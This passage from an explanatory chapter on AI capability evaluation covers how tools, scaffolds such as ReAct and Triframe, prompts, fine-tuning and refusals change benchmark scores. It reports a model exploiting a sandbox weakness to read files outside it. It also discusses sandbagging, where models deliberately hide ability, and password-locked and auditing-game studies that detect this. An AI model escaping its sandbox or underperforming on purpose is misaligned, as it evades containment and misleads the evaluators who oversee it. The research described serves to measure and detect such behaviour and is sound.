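| The model with the tools | 50% | 50% |

A developer that reported both scores would publish 10% without tools and 50% with them in either test. But in the first test, the model adds only 5 points to what an unskilled person could already do with the tools. In the second, the tools are useless to that person without the model, which is a much stronger reason to restrict the model. Publishing both scores is better than publishing one, but it leaves out the middle row, which is needed for the comparison that matters most in deciding how much risk the model adds.

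Sometimes the hidden help comes from another model. In some evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the combination came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9, which was 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 by itself. Fable 5's standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The combined score fairly describes a service that passes refused questions to a second model, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 itself.

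A model may also gain access to resources that evaluators didn't intend to provide. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Because a list of permitted tools doesn't show everything a model used, evaluators also need to check the logs.

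### A biology assessment from September 2026

In the same system card, Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic used both automated tests and tests run by people, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

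The two thresholds raise different questions about tools. Someone with a basic technical background already has a search engine, so a test for CB-1 that forbids searching would be unrealistic. But if the model can search and the evaluators have no baseline, they may credit the model with help that the person could have found alone. The most useful comparison is between people with only the internet and people with both the internet and the model.

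For CB-2, the comparison is with an expert, who can be expected to use specialised software, so a model without that software hasn't had a fair chance to match the expert. But if the software does the difficult part by itself, a high score may show only that the model can operate it, which a novice might also learn to do. Evaluators could check this by having a non-expert run the software on the same tasks.

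Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 would therefore be too pessimistic if search or other tools accounted for most of the model's performance, while its finding that the model falls short of CB-2 would be too optimistic if the model lacked a program that an expert would use.

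## Changing the scaffold around the same model

Two scaffolds can give a model the same tools and token budget and still produce different scores, because they differ in what the model reads before it acts and in whether anything checks its work. The closest school equivalent might be an exam that requires every student to hand in an outline before starting the essay. The outline gives students no new information, but some will write better essays because of it.

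### How ReAct and Triframe work

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two scaffolds. One of them, ReAct, is a simple loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. A model looking for a flaw in a program might give it a very long input, see it crash, and open the part of the code that handles input.

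Triframe adds three stages before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, then repeats the cycle. The advisor, actors and raters are separate calls to the same model with different instructions, so they add no knowledge of the subject beyond what the model already has.

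Triframe therefore can't supply a missing fact, as a search engine can, but it makes the model consider alternatives before acting. Like a command line, it is an accommodation if the score is meant to show what a capable criminal could get from the model. But if the score is meant to show whether the model works carefully when left alone, Triframe is a modification, because it supplies some of that care.

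### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

Some readers doubted METR's time horizons because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested whether those scaffolds gave longer horizons. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also mainly a loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

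METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and compared the result with its earlier measurement in ReAct. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and compared that with Triframe. To see how much of any difference could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything GPT-5 did better in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

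Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than its own scaffolds. It found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

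METR lists several limits. Its versions of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and a prompt telling the model not to give up early might have raised the scores moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a sister model of GPT-5, might use the Codex scaffold much better. METR doubts that its horizon would be more than twice as long, but that leaves room for quite a large effect. The companies also designed these products mostly for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help when there was no user, and Opus in Claude Code once submitted a poor solution because it had reached the last step of its plan.

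METR's result is good evidence against a very large advantage for the companies' scaffolds on its tasks, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that the same model, Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In METR's formula for the time horizon, with β = 1 and tasks of equal length, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success. The gain would then lengthen the horizon by a factor of

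(0.554 / 0.446) / (0.459 / 0.541) ≈ 1.46

METR's uncertainty is often larger than that, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A larger effect on the GAIA benchmark

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026), Starace preregistered the hypotheses, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

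The first scaffold was ReAct. The second had a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed the answer and could send it back for more work. Starace modelled it on Triframe but renamed it because it reviews answers, while Triframe compares possible actions. In the third scaffold, a planner wrote a complete plan without using tools, and an executor then carried it out. The table shows the success rates on the harder questions.

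| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

When attempts that failed because of a software fault are excluded, Opus gained 28 points from the planner, actor and rater, moving from well behind Gemini to well ahead. The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended the attempt. If those attempts count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% with the planner, actor and rater, a gain of 14 points, and stays behind Gemini. By METR's rules these were spurious failures, and the best remedy would have been to rerun them. Excluding them could overstate the gain if the fault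 occurred mostly on difficult questions.

The tools also differed: ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so part of Opus's gain may come from better tools. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. Switching from the planner, actor and rater to the planner and executor lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Haiku may have written plans that were not good enough to follow, though Starace did not establish the cause.

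Greater use of computing doesn't seem to explain the gains. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the planner and executor, and it also produced the most output tokens. However, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. A separate planning stage may help less when a model already does this, so METR's models may have had less to gain.

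Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the differences were 26, 22 and 28. Starace suggests that good elicitation may matter more for strong models when a task is hard enough to need all their ability, or that Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions.

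Figures for software engineering are closer to Starace's prediction. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, gives scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but a narrower range, from 73.2% to 77.6%, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range combines two models, so the effect of the scaffold alone could be even smaller. Developers train recent models heavily on software engineering, which may make the models less dependent on any particular scaffold.

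### Safety behaviour and question format

The studies discussed so far measure what models can do, while *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026, revised October) measures how safely they behave. It tests six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions), and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

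On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a scaffold in which a critic reviewed the answer, and only 68.6% with map-reduce. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls to the model ("workers") handle the parts, and a final call combines the results. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the workers usually received their part without the answer options. This omission resembles METR's example of a bug that truncates the instructions.

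Gringras tried to fix this by giving every worker the options and telling it to consider them. Out of 200 questions, Opus 4.6 gave safe answers to 189 when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 after the fix, which therefore recovered 29 of the 32 lost safe answers. The fix recovered between 40% and 66% of the loss for three other models and none for Llama 4. Missing options therefore explain much of the drop for some models, but the fix also changed the workers' instructions, so it doesn't completely isolate the cause.

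A separate experiment with 220 questions and five models measured the effect of question format. Removing the answer options and having the model answer in its own words raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 percentage points on sycophancy, 5.7 on misconceptions and 4.8 on bias. Within each format, the scaffold hardly mattered as long as every worker saw the whole question. On the multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were good both with the scaffold and without it. But software scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open ones, so some of the format effect may come from the difference in scoring.

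The small average effect of ReAct and the critic is a poor guide to their effect on dangerous capabilities, because these questions needed few actions and only about a quarter of the ReAct attempts used a tool. Averages also hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy fell by 16.8 percentage points for Opus and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4.

Safety tests also make it less clear which help is acceptable. The critic's instructions were to look for unsafe and biased answers, which is part of what the benchmarks test. With the critic, models more often answered that a passage did not contain enough information to answer a question about a person. This was right for ambiguous passages, but accuracy on passages that did contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic is therefore a modification unless the score describes a product that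 includes it.

### Which models don't need the scaffold?

In human testing, the strict version of the interaction hypothesis is that an accommodation should help only the students who need it. Researchers usually identify those students by a diagnosis made outside the test. Models have no such diagnosis. One substitute is to compare weak models with strong ones, as Starace's prediction did, but a model can do badly at a task without facing a barrier, just as a student can get low marks without having a disability.

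A better comparison group would be models that already do what the scaffold makes them do. If the scaffold forces a model to plan, these would be models whose transcripts show them planning without it. Evaluators could also test the scaffold on one model with its reasoning mode on and off, to see whether the scaffold helps only when the mode is off. Kettler and Dembitzer's advice to group students by measured impairments follows the same principle.

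METR's preliminary data suggest that some pairs of models contain no such group. Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Triframe. If this holds up, each model does worse in the other's best scaffold, so a test that used only one scaffold would favour one model. Claude models gained from the more elaborate scaffolds in Starace's study, but that study used different scaffolds, different tasks and a later version of Opus.

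Other models show the same pattern. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed an earlier set of GAIA results and found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, shows that for models from 2026, the effect of using Claude Code instead of Codex also depends on the model.

A scaffold that helps strong models most, as the planner, actor and rater did on GAIA's harder questions, reverses the pattern expected of an accommodation. But removing a barrier can also produce this result. Suppose a faulty scaffold ruins half of all runs that would otherwise succeed. A strong model that would succeed 80% of the time scores 40%, and a weak one that would succeed 20% of the time scores 10%. Repairing the fault raises the strong model's score by 40 points and the weak one's by 10. In schools, students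 without disabilities usually don't face the barrier, so they gain nothing when it is removed. Here both models face it, and the strong one gains more because it was losing more successful runs.

Using a scaffold may also require its own skills. A scaffold with a planner is most useful to a model that writes good plans, just as a screen reader is most useful to someone who has learned to use one. Newer models also gain more from larger token budgets on some tasks, but this doesn't mean the extra tokens are a substitute for the models' own ability.

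The expected pattern can be just as misleading. A scaffold with built-in instructions for breaking into a network would probably help weak models most, because strong ones can already produce the steps without it. The scaffold would pass the interaction test even though it did part of the work the evaluation was meant to measure, like the dictionary on the spelling test.

The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction as well. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat AI agents as test takers and assume that the abilities of the model and the scaffold simply add up:

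P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model + scaffold − difficulty))

In this equation a better scaffold adds the same amount for every model, but the gain in percentage points varies. Adding 1 raises a 50% chance of success to 73% and a 90% chance to 96%. The weaker model gains almost four times as many percentage points, even though the equation contains no interaction. Ge and colleagues found that the equation predicts results for new combinations of models and scaffolds better than a simple baseline does. Starace found strong evidence of an interaction even on this scale, so adding the two abilities seems to be a useful approximation that fails for some scaffolds.

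Evaluators would learn more by checking whether the gains appear where the barrier was, as Weston did by comparing word problems with plain calculations. If a new scaffold is supposed to stop a model from forgetting earlier steps, it should help on long tasks and in runs where the model had forgotten them, and make little difference elsewhere.

### The model or the pair as the test taker

These comparisons treat the model as the test taker and the scaffold as part of the test conditions. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), instead defines an AI agent as a model together with its scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of its textbook, likewise treats the pair as the test taker when a test involves acting over many steps. If the pair is the test taker, changing the scaffold is neither an accommodation nor a modification, because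 a different test taker is taking the same test.

Whether a ranking compares models or fixed model-scaffold pairs affects how far readers can trust it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would stay the same under similar conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of models, which should hold when the scaffold changes, scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

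Adding more tasks does little to fix this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V_model / (V_model + V_fit / n)

where V_model is the variance between models, V_fit is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 at most, and four scaffolds give 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would improve the reliability of the model rankings they studied by less than 0.1.

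Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark score is well defined only as a property of a model and scaffold together. Such a score suits a company choosing which product to buy, but a dangerous-capability evaluation often has to cover pairs that nobody has built yet. Someone who steals a model's weights can try it in many scaffolds, so the evaluation needs to consider the best pair that person could put together, not just the one the developer happened to test. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing in the scaffold people will actually use when the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and taking the best result from several scaffolds when the aim is to find the maximum.

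Taking the best of several scores biases the result upward, because the highest score probably benefited from chance. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest will be nearly 5 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on a development set and reporting its score on separate tasks, as METR's guidelines allow.

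A developer may also train a model inside its own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could do this with Claude and Claude Code, although their data can't show whether it has. Such a model might do badly in other scaffolds for the same reason that a student who has always typed might do badly in a handwritten exam. Testing it in a standard scaffold would then add a barrier, and moving it back to the familiar one would be an accommodation. Someone who stole the model might not have the developer's scaffold, but Claude Code's software has already leaked by accident once.

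### Do concepts from human testing apply to models?

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) objects to giving AI models tests designed for people, and compares the practice to using a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. Designers of personality and intelligence tests choose and score the questions using the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so although it will still receive a score, nobody has shown that the score measures the same trait, or that the model has the trait at all.

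The objection weakens the interaction test, which compares groups drawn from larger populations. Three of Starace's five models come from one company, and the five are not a fair sample of any wider population. An accommodation is also defined by comparison with ordinary scores, and it is unclear what an "ordinary" model would be.

But the objection is much weaker against tests that evaluators build for AI models. If a model breaks into a server, evaluators can establish that it did so without calibrating the test on people. METR's time horizons, however, are based on how long people take to complete tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that a different scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, so the tasks that take people longest may be the hardest for a model in one scaffold but not in another.

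Evaluators still have to say what a success or failure means. If a scaffold gives the model a plan for the break-in, they need to know whether planning was part of what they wanted to measure. This question would arise even if no one had ever tested a human. Sühr and colleagues themselves ask for tests designed for AI, starting with a definition of the construct.

They also recommend checking measurement invariance, meaning that test takers with the same ability should have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever their group. Evaluators could apply this to scaffolds by checking whether models that are equally able across many scaffolds also do equally well in the one they plan to use. If Claude models consistently beat equally able GPT models in Claude Code, their scores there are not a fair comparison of the models, though they may still be a fair comparison of the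 model-scaffold pairs. The check needs results from many models in several scaffolds, and most of the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues took from one large leaderboard had only two scaffolds.

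## Prompts, worked examples and extra training

Evaluators who keep the same scaffold, tools and token budget can still change a model's score by rewording the prompt, adding examples to it, or training the model further before the test. Some of these changes only clarify the task, while others may teach the model how to do it. The table lists six of them in rough order of how much they add, with the earlier task of finding and reporting a flaw in a program as the example.

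| Change | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | A description of the report format | The rules of the test |
| General advice | "Check your answer before you submit it" | A habit that helps on most tasks |
| Worked examples | Two other programs, each with a correct report | The format, and perhaps a method |
| Task-specific hint | "Look at the code that reads passwords" | Part of the answer |
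| Training to follow instructions | Practice at carrying out requests of all kinds | The ability to take almost any test |
| Training on the tested kind of task | Thousands of programs with known flaws | Possibly the target skill itself |

The order is only rough, because a change that takes more work doesn't always supply more of the skill being tested. Training a model to follow instructions takes much more work than writing a hint, but it usually supplies less of that skill. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared models with and without such training and found that it improved their performance on language tasks but hardly changed their underlying competence.

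Clear instructions are the easiest case. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rejected "$7.00" but accepted "$7" for the same question. Telling models how to write amounts of money would remove that barrier without helping them with the mathematics.

Worked examples are harder to classify. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the skill being tested. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, evaluators may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but they may not include a French–English dictionary. Worked examples can fall anywhere between these two. Ten translated words show the model what the task is, while ten thousand amount to a dictionary.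 Evaluators can test the model on words that the examples left out. If it translates those correctly, it didn't learn them from the prompt.

The same check works for training. Help becomes teaching when it supplies something the evaluators wanted to find already in the model, which can happen at any step from worked examples onwards.

### Nested grammar

A dispute about grammar shows how much difference a few examples can make. In the sentence "The key that the guards near the doors carry is rusty", the verb "is" must agree with "key", even though the plural nouns "guards" and "doors" come between them. Such sentences get harder with more nested clauses.

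Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, recount how Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback beforehand, while the models had received only the test. In a study first released in 2022, Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, intended to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

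Nobody had retrained the models, so their earlier failures can't have shown that they lacked the skill. It also seems unlikely that a few examples taught them English grammar, especially since they succeeded on the deeper sentences. Millière and Rathkopf call the missing preparation an auxiliary task demand, which they define much as test designers define an access skill. The demand has to lower performance and be conceptually independent of what the test is meant to measure.

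The examples may have taught the model a shortcut. In many nested sentences the first noun goes with the last verb, so a model using this pattern could answer correctly without working out the clauses in between. The people could have learned the same shortcut from their training and feedback. In that case the comparison would still be fair, but neither score would be a good measure of grammatical ability.

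Others doubt that a model can have a competence that its performance doesn't show. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Katzir, who argued that people can recover from a grammatical mistake given more time, but that "further time and resources are of no use" to language models. This may have been a reasonable view of the models of the time, but it is wrong about current ones, which often do better when they can write out more of their reasoning.

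Researchers also disagree about how to question a model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study by Dentella and colleagues, who asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models did only slightly better than chance and tended to say yes. Hu and colleagues took the same sentences in pairs, one grammatical and one not, and compared the probabilities that models assigned to each. By this measure, models scored at or near the maximum on most types of sentence. The exception was sentences with nested clauses, on which people also do little better than chance.

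Dentella, Leivada and their colleagues replied that the comparison was no longer fair, because nobody can read such probabilities from a person. They are right if the aim is to compare models' judgements with people's, since the new method changes the test only for the models. If the aim is to find out what a model has learned about grammar, the method removes a barrier to measuring that knowledge. For dangerous capabilities, the model's actual answers matter more. A correct answer that a model never gives is of little use to a criminal, even if the model assigns it a high probability, unless the criminal can train the model to give it.

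### Giving people and models the same preparation

Researchers can also make the comparison fair by giving people no practice. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 nested sentences and asked models comprehension questions about them. They also tested 24 volunteers, each of whom saw only one sentence, so that nobody could get used to the format. Lampinen compared people and models after both had practice, while this study compared them when both were new to the format. Either comparison can be fair, but scores with and without practice measure slightly different things.

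The models in this study, all from 2025 or earlier, answered about 80% of the questions correctly with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% with six. These figures are with reasoning mode off, and switching it on improved accuracy. The results don't contradict Lampinen's, because answering questions about who did what to whom is harder than choosing the right form of a verb. The human data are too limited for a precise comparison, with three people per sentence and no sentences with more than four nested clauses.

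More recent studies usually try to match the conditions from the start. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), GPT-5 received the same written instructions as the human participants, plus an explanation of how to format its responses. The explanation is an accommodation, because formatting had nothing to do with the game.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, gives people much more preparation. It paid each of 24 experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, when they knew only in general terms what problem they would face. They then had the same computing and time limits as the AI systems, and the same AI model to write their code. The reading seems fair, since a model has already absorbed a lot of research in training and an expert may need to catch up on a neighbouring field. But the human baseline for each task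 is the best of at least two attempts, so it is higher than a typical expert would achieve.

The AI and human tests often can't be matched perfectly, so readers need to know how they differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to report any important differences, such as whether people could use the internet or biological design tools. Preparation time and practice questions would be sensible additions to that list.

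### Test preparation and practice on live questions

Schools have long had rules on how much practice is legitimate. Rodriguez and Thurlow say that students develop access skills mostly by taking tests, and that preparation can help those who have taken few. They recommend practice for anyone facing an unfamiliar type of question. The worst abuse is practising on the actual test questions, because the score then no longer supports any conclusion about the rest of the subject. They also object to neglecting the subject itself to study old questions.

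These rules carry over to models quite well. Worked examples and training to follow instructions are like practice with the format. Training on the test's own questions is like practising on live exam questions, and METR says developers shouldn't train models on solutions to its tasks. Training on a large set of very similar tasks is closer to drilling with old exam papers.

Whether an evaluator needs to train a model on tasks similar to those in the test depends on the threat model. Someone who steals a model can train it on thousands of break-ins, so an evaluator who wants to know what the thief could achieve may have to do the same. But training on the test questions themselves spoils the score whichever attacker the evaluator has in mind, because real targets will be different and memorised solutions won't help against them.

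AI evaluators also have a reason to train a model on tasks close to the test that doesn't apply in schools. The model might do badly on purpose, whereas a student who wants a good mark won't hide what they know. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why choosing the training tasks is difficult. If they are nearly the same as the test tasks, the model may learn the skill from them. If they are very different, the model may do its best on them but still hide its ability on the test. Evaluators with only a small collection of tasks may not be able to avoid both problems.

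### Learning during a test

Test takers can also get used to a test's format while taking it. By question 30, a student has had 29 questions of practice. A model that starts every question in a new conversation doesn't benefit from this practice, because it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Worked examples in the prompt can substitute for it.

Evaluators could instead ask all the questions in one conversation, but earlier questions might then contain clues to later ones, and their order could affect the score. Truong and colleagues distinguish between measuring an ability that stays fixed during the test and measuring one that changes, perhaps because of the test. Most exams and AI benchmarks assume that the ability stays fixed. If it changes, an average over all the questions doesn't measure the test taker's ability at either the start or the end of the test.

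Some tests should measure learning. In the study of conventions, participants played 50 rounds with the same partner so that the researchers could see whether the pair would develop shared ways of describing things. Wiping the model's memory after each round would have been a modification. Wiping it partway through a simulated attack that lasts many hours would be one too, since a capable attacker learns about the network along the way. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their framework because the right response can depend on values. But breaking into a server either works or doesn't, so their distinction between accommodation and modification should still be useful for such tests.

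### Refusals

A biology student who refuses on principle to dissect a frog hasn't shown that they can't do it. Similarly, when a model refuses to help with an attack, evaluators learn about its behaviour but almost nothing about its ability.

As with extra training, whether the refusal should count depends on the actor. Someone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal, but for someone who can only use a guarded service, where the developer controls the model and its safeguards, it is part of what is being tested. Suppose a model would succeed at a task 70% of the time if it tried, but refuses nine requests in ten. If it is as likely to succeed on the requests it accepts as on the others, a person who asks the service once has a 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% chance of success. Both figures are correct, but they measure different constructs. Publishing only the 7% would badly understate how dangerous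 the model would be if somebody stole it.

The 7% isn't a safe estimate for the service either, because people who want to misuse it will try more than once. Evaluators therefore have to test the model and its safeguards together, with skilled people acting as determined users. Redwood Research describes this as replacing the real adversary with a team at least as capable, so that the team's results set an upper limit on what the adversary could do.

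Developers often test a separate "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to assist with any request, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The same version can be used for many evaluations, but its scores don't describe the model that the public uses. The helpful-only version may also underperform. Redwood Research suggests that some reluctance to do harm could survive the training, and that a model that has learned to imitate people might answer as a person would even when it could do better.

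Some refusals are mistakes rather than deliberate safeguards. METR gives the example of a model that says it can't use the internet when it can. Clear instructions about the available tools will often correct this. The correction is an accommodation even in a test of the guarded service, as long as ordinary users receive the same instructions.

### Models trained to hide a skill

Refusals are easy to see, but a model that sandbags (hides its true ability) may just look incompetent. To test whether extra training would expose sandbagging, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with known skills.

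The researchers used password-locked models, which METR also recommends for checking an elicitation procedure. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one, and the researchers tried to recover its full performance by other means. They could measure each model's score with the password, so they knew how much performance there was to recover. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

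On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a complete solution. Demonstrations on one type of problem often restored performance on others too, even when the researchers had locked each type with a different password.

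This fast recovery is strong evidence that the model already had the skills. One solved programming problem can't contain everything the model needs to solve thousands of others, so the demonstration must have changed which of its existing abilities it used.

Failing to recover a skill is much weaker evidence that the skill is absent. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a mediocre model, the locked models improved but often stayed well below their true level. When they only rewarded correct answers, without demonstrations, recovery depended on how good the model's visible answers were. A model that almost never solved a mathematics problem had almost no successes to reward. This is a serious limitation for the most capable models, because people may be unable to demonstrate the skills they are looking for.

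The hidden skill may also have been easier to recover than a naturally hidden one would be, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to perform well on exactly these tasks when given the password. When they locked some very small models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the experiment more realistic by having one team train the models and another try to identify which were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration from the test restored the hidden performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the investigators wrongly continued to suspect it. Some of these gains may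 be due to chance, because the investigators tried many training lengths and kept the highest score.

The clearest case of teaching was tic-tac-toe. Most models, honest or not, rose to nearly 100% after seeing one winning game. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen. Showing the game amounted to giving models practice on an actual test question, and the score afterwards doesn't measure skill at tic-tac-toe. An opponent that varied its replies would have shown whether a model could play or was only repeating moves.

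A gain can also be misleading when a model really is hiding something. On a set of hacking exercises, the password raised one sandbagging model's score by 13 points, while training on a demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points can't have come from the skill that the password unlocked. The demonstration may have taught the model something or removed another barrier unrelated to the password. An evaluator who took the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

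By October 2026 researchers were questioning whether the locked models were hard enough to unlock to be a good test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a model's hidden ability is easy to recover, a successful method has shown only that the lock was weak. It proposes models that keep their abilities hidden under both prompting and further training. But training a model so thoroughly to do badly might destroy the ability, so the designers have to show that it is still there for a failed attempt at recovery to mean anything.

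### Telling recovery from new learning

Researchers know in advance what a locked model can do, but they don't know this about an ordinary model, so they need some other way to decide whether training has drawn out a skill or created it.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call training elicitation if it makes a model more likely to do things that were already within its practical reach, and creation if it extends that reach. They argue that the type of training doesn't determine which of the two it is. They count much of the training that teaches models to follow instructions and use the right format as elicitation.

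Their mathematics shows how a large gain can still be elicitation. Suppose training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong answer with 0, but also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best the model can then do is

new odds of success = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, although it could already produce the right answer before the training. A model that succeeded once in a billion attempts would still almost always fail.

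Whether a skill counts as within reach therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. An evaluator who makes 10 attempts will probably conclude that the first model lacks the skill, while one who makes several thousand will almost certainly see it succeed. Li and Liu accept this and say that a capability claim should therefore specify the mechanism behind a gain as well as the gain itself. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't provide a test that evaluators could run.

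Other researchers try to measure how much new information a model needs from training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from training the whole model. A hundred 32-bit weights hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is room for very little new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

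Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that evaluators can calculate from ordinary training records. It uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer. In bits, a probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1, and a probability of 1/16 means a loss of 4. The excess description length, or EDL, is

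EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on each training example just before the model learns from it, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. It is roughly the amount of useful information that the model took from the examples.

Two imaginary models both start with a loss of 4 bits and reach 1 bit after five examples. One already has the skill and only needs to identify the task, so its loss drops to 1 after a single example. The other has to learn the skill, and its loss stays at 4 for two examples, then falls by 1 with each further example.

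| Examples | Skill present: final loss | Skill present: EDL per example | Skill absent: final loss | Skill absent: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
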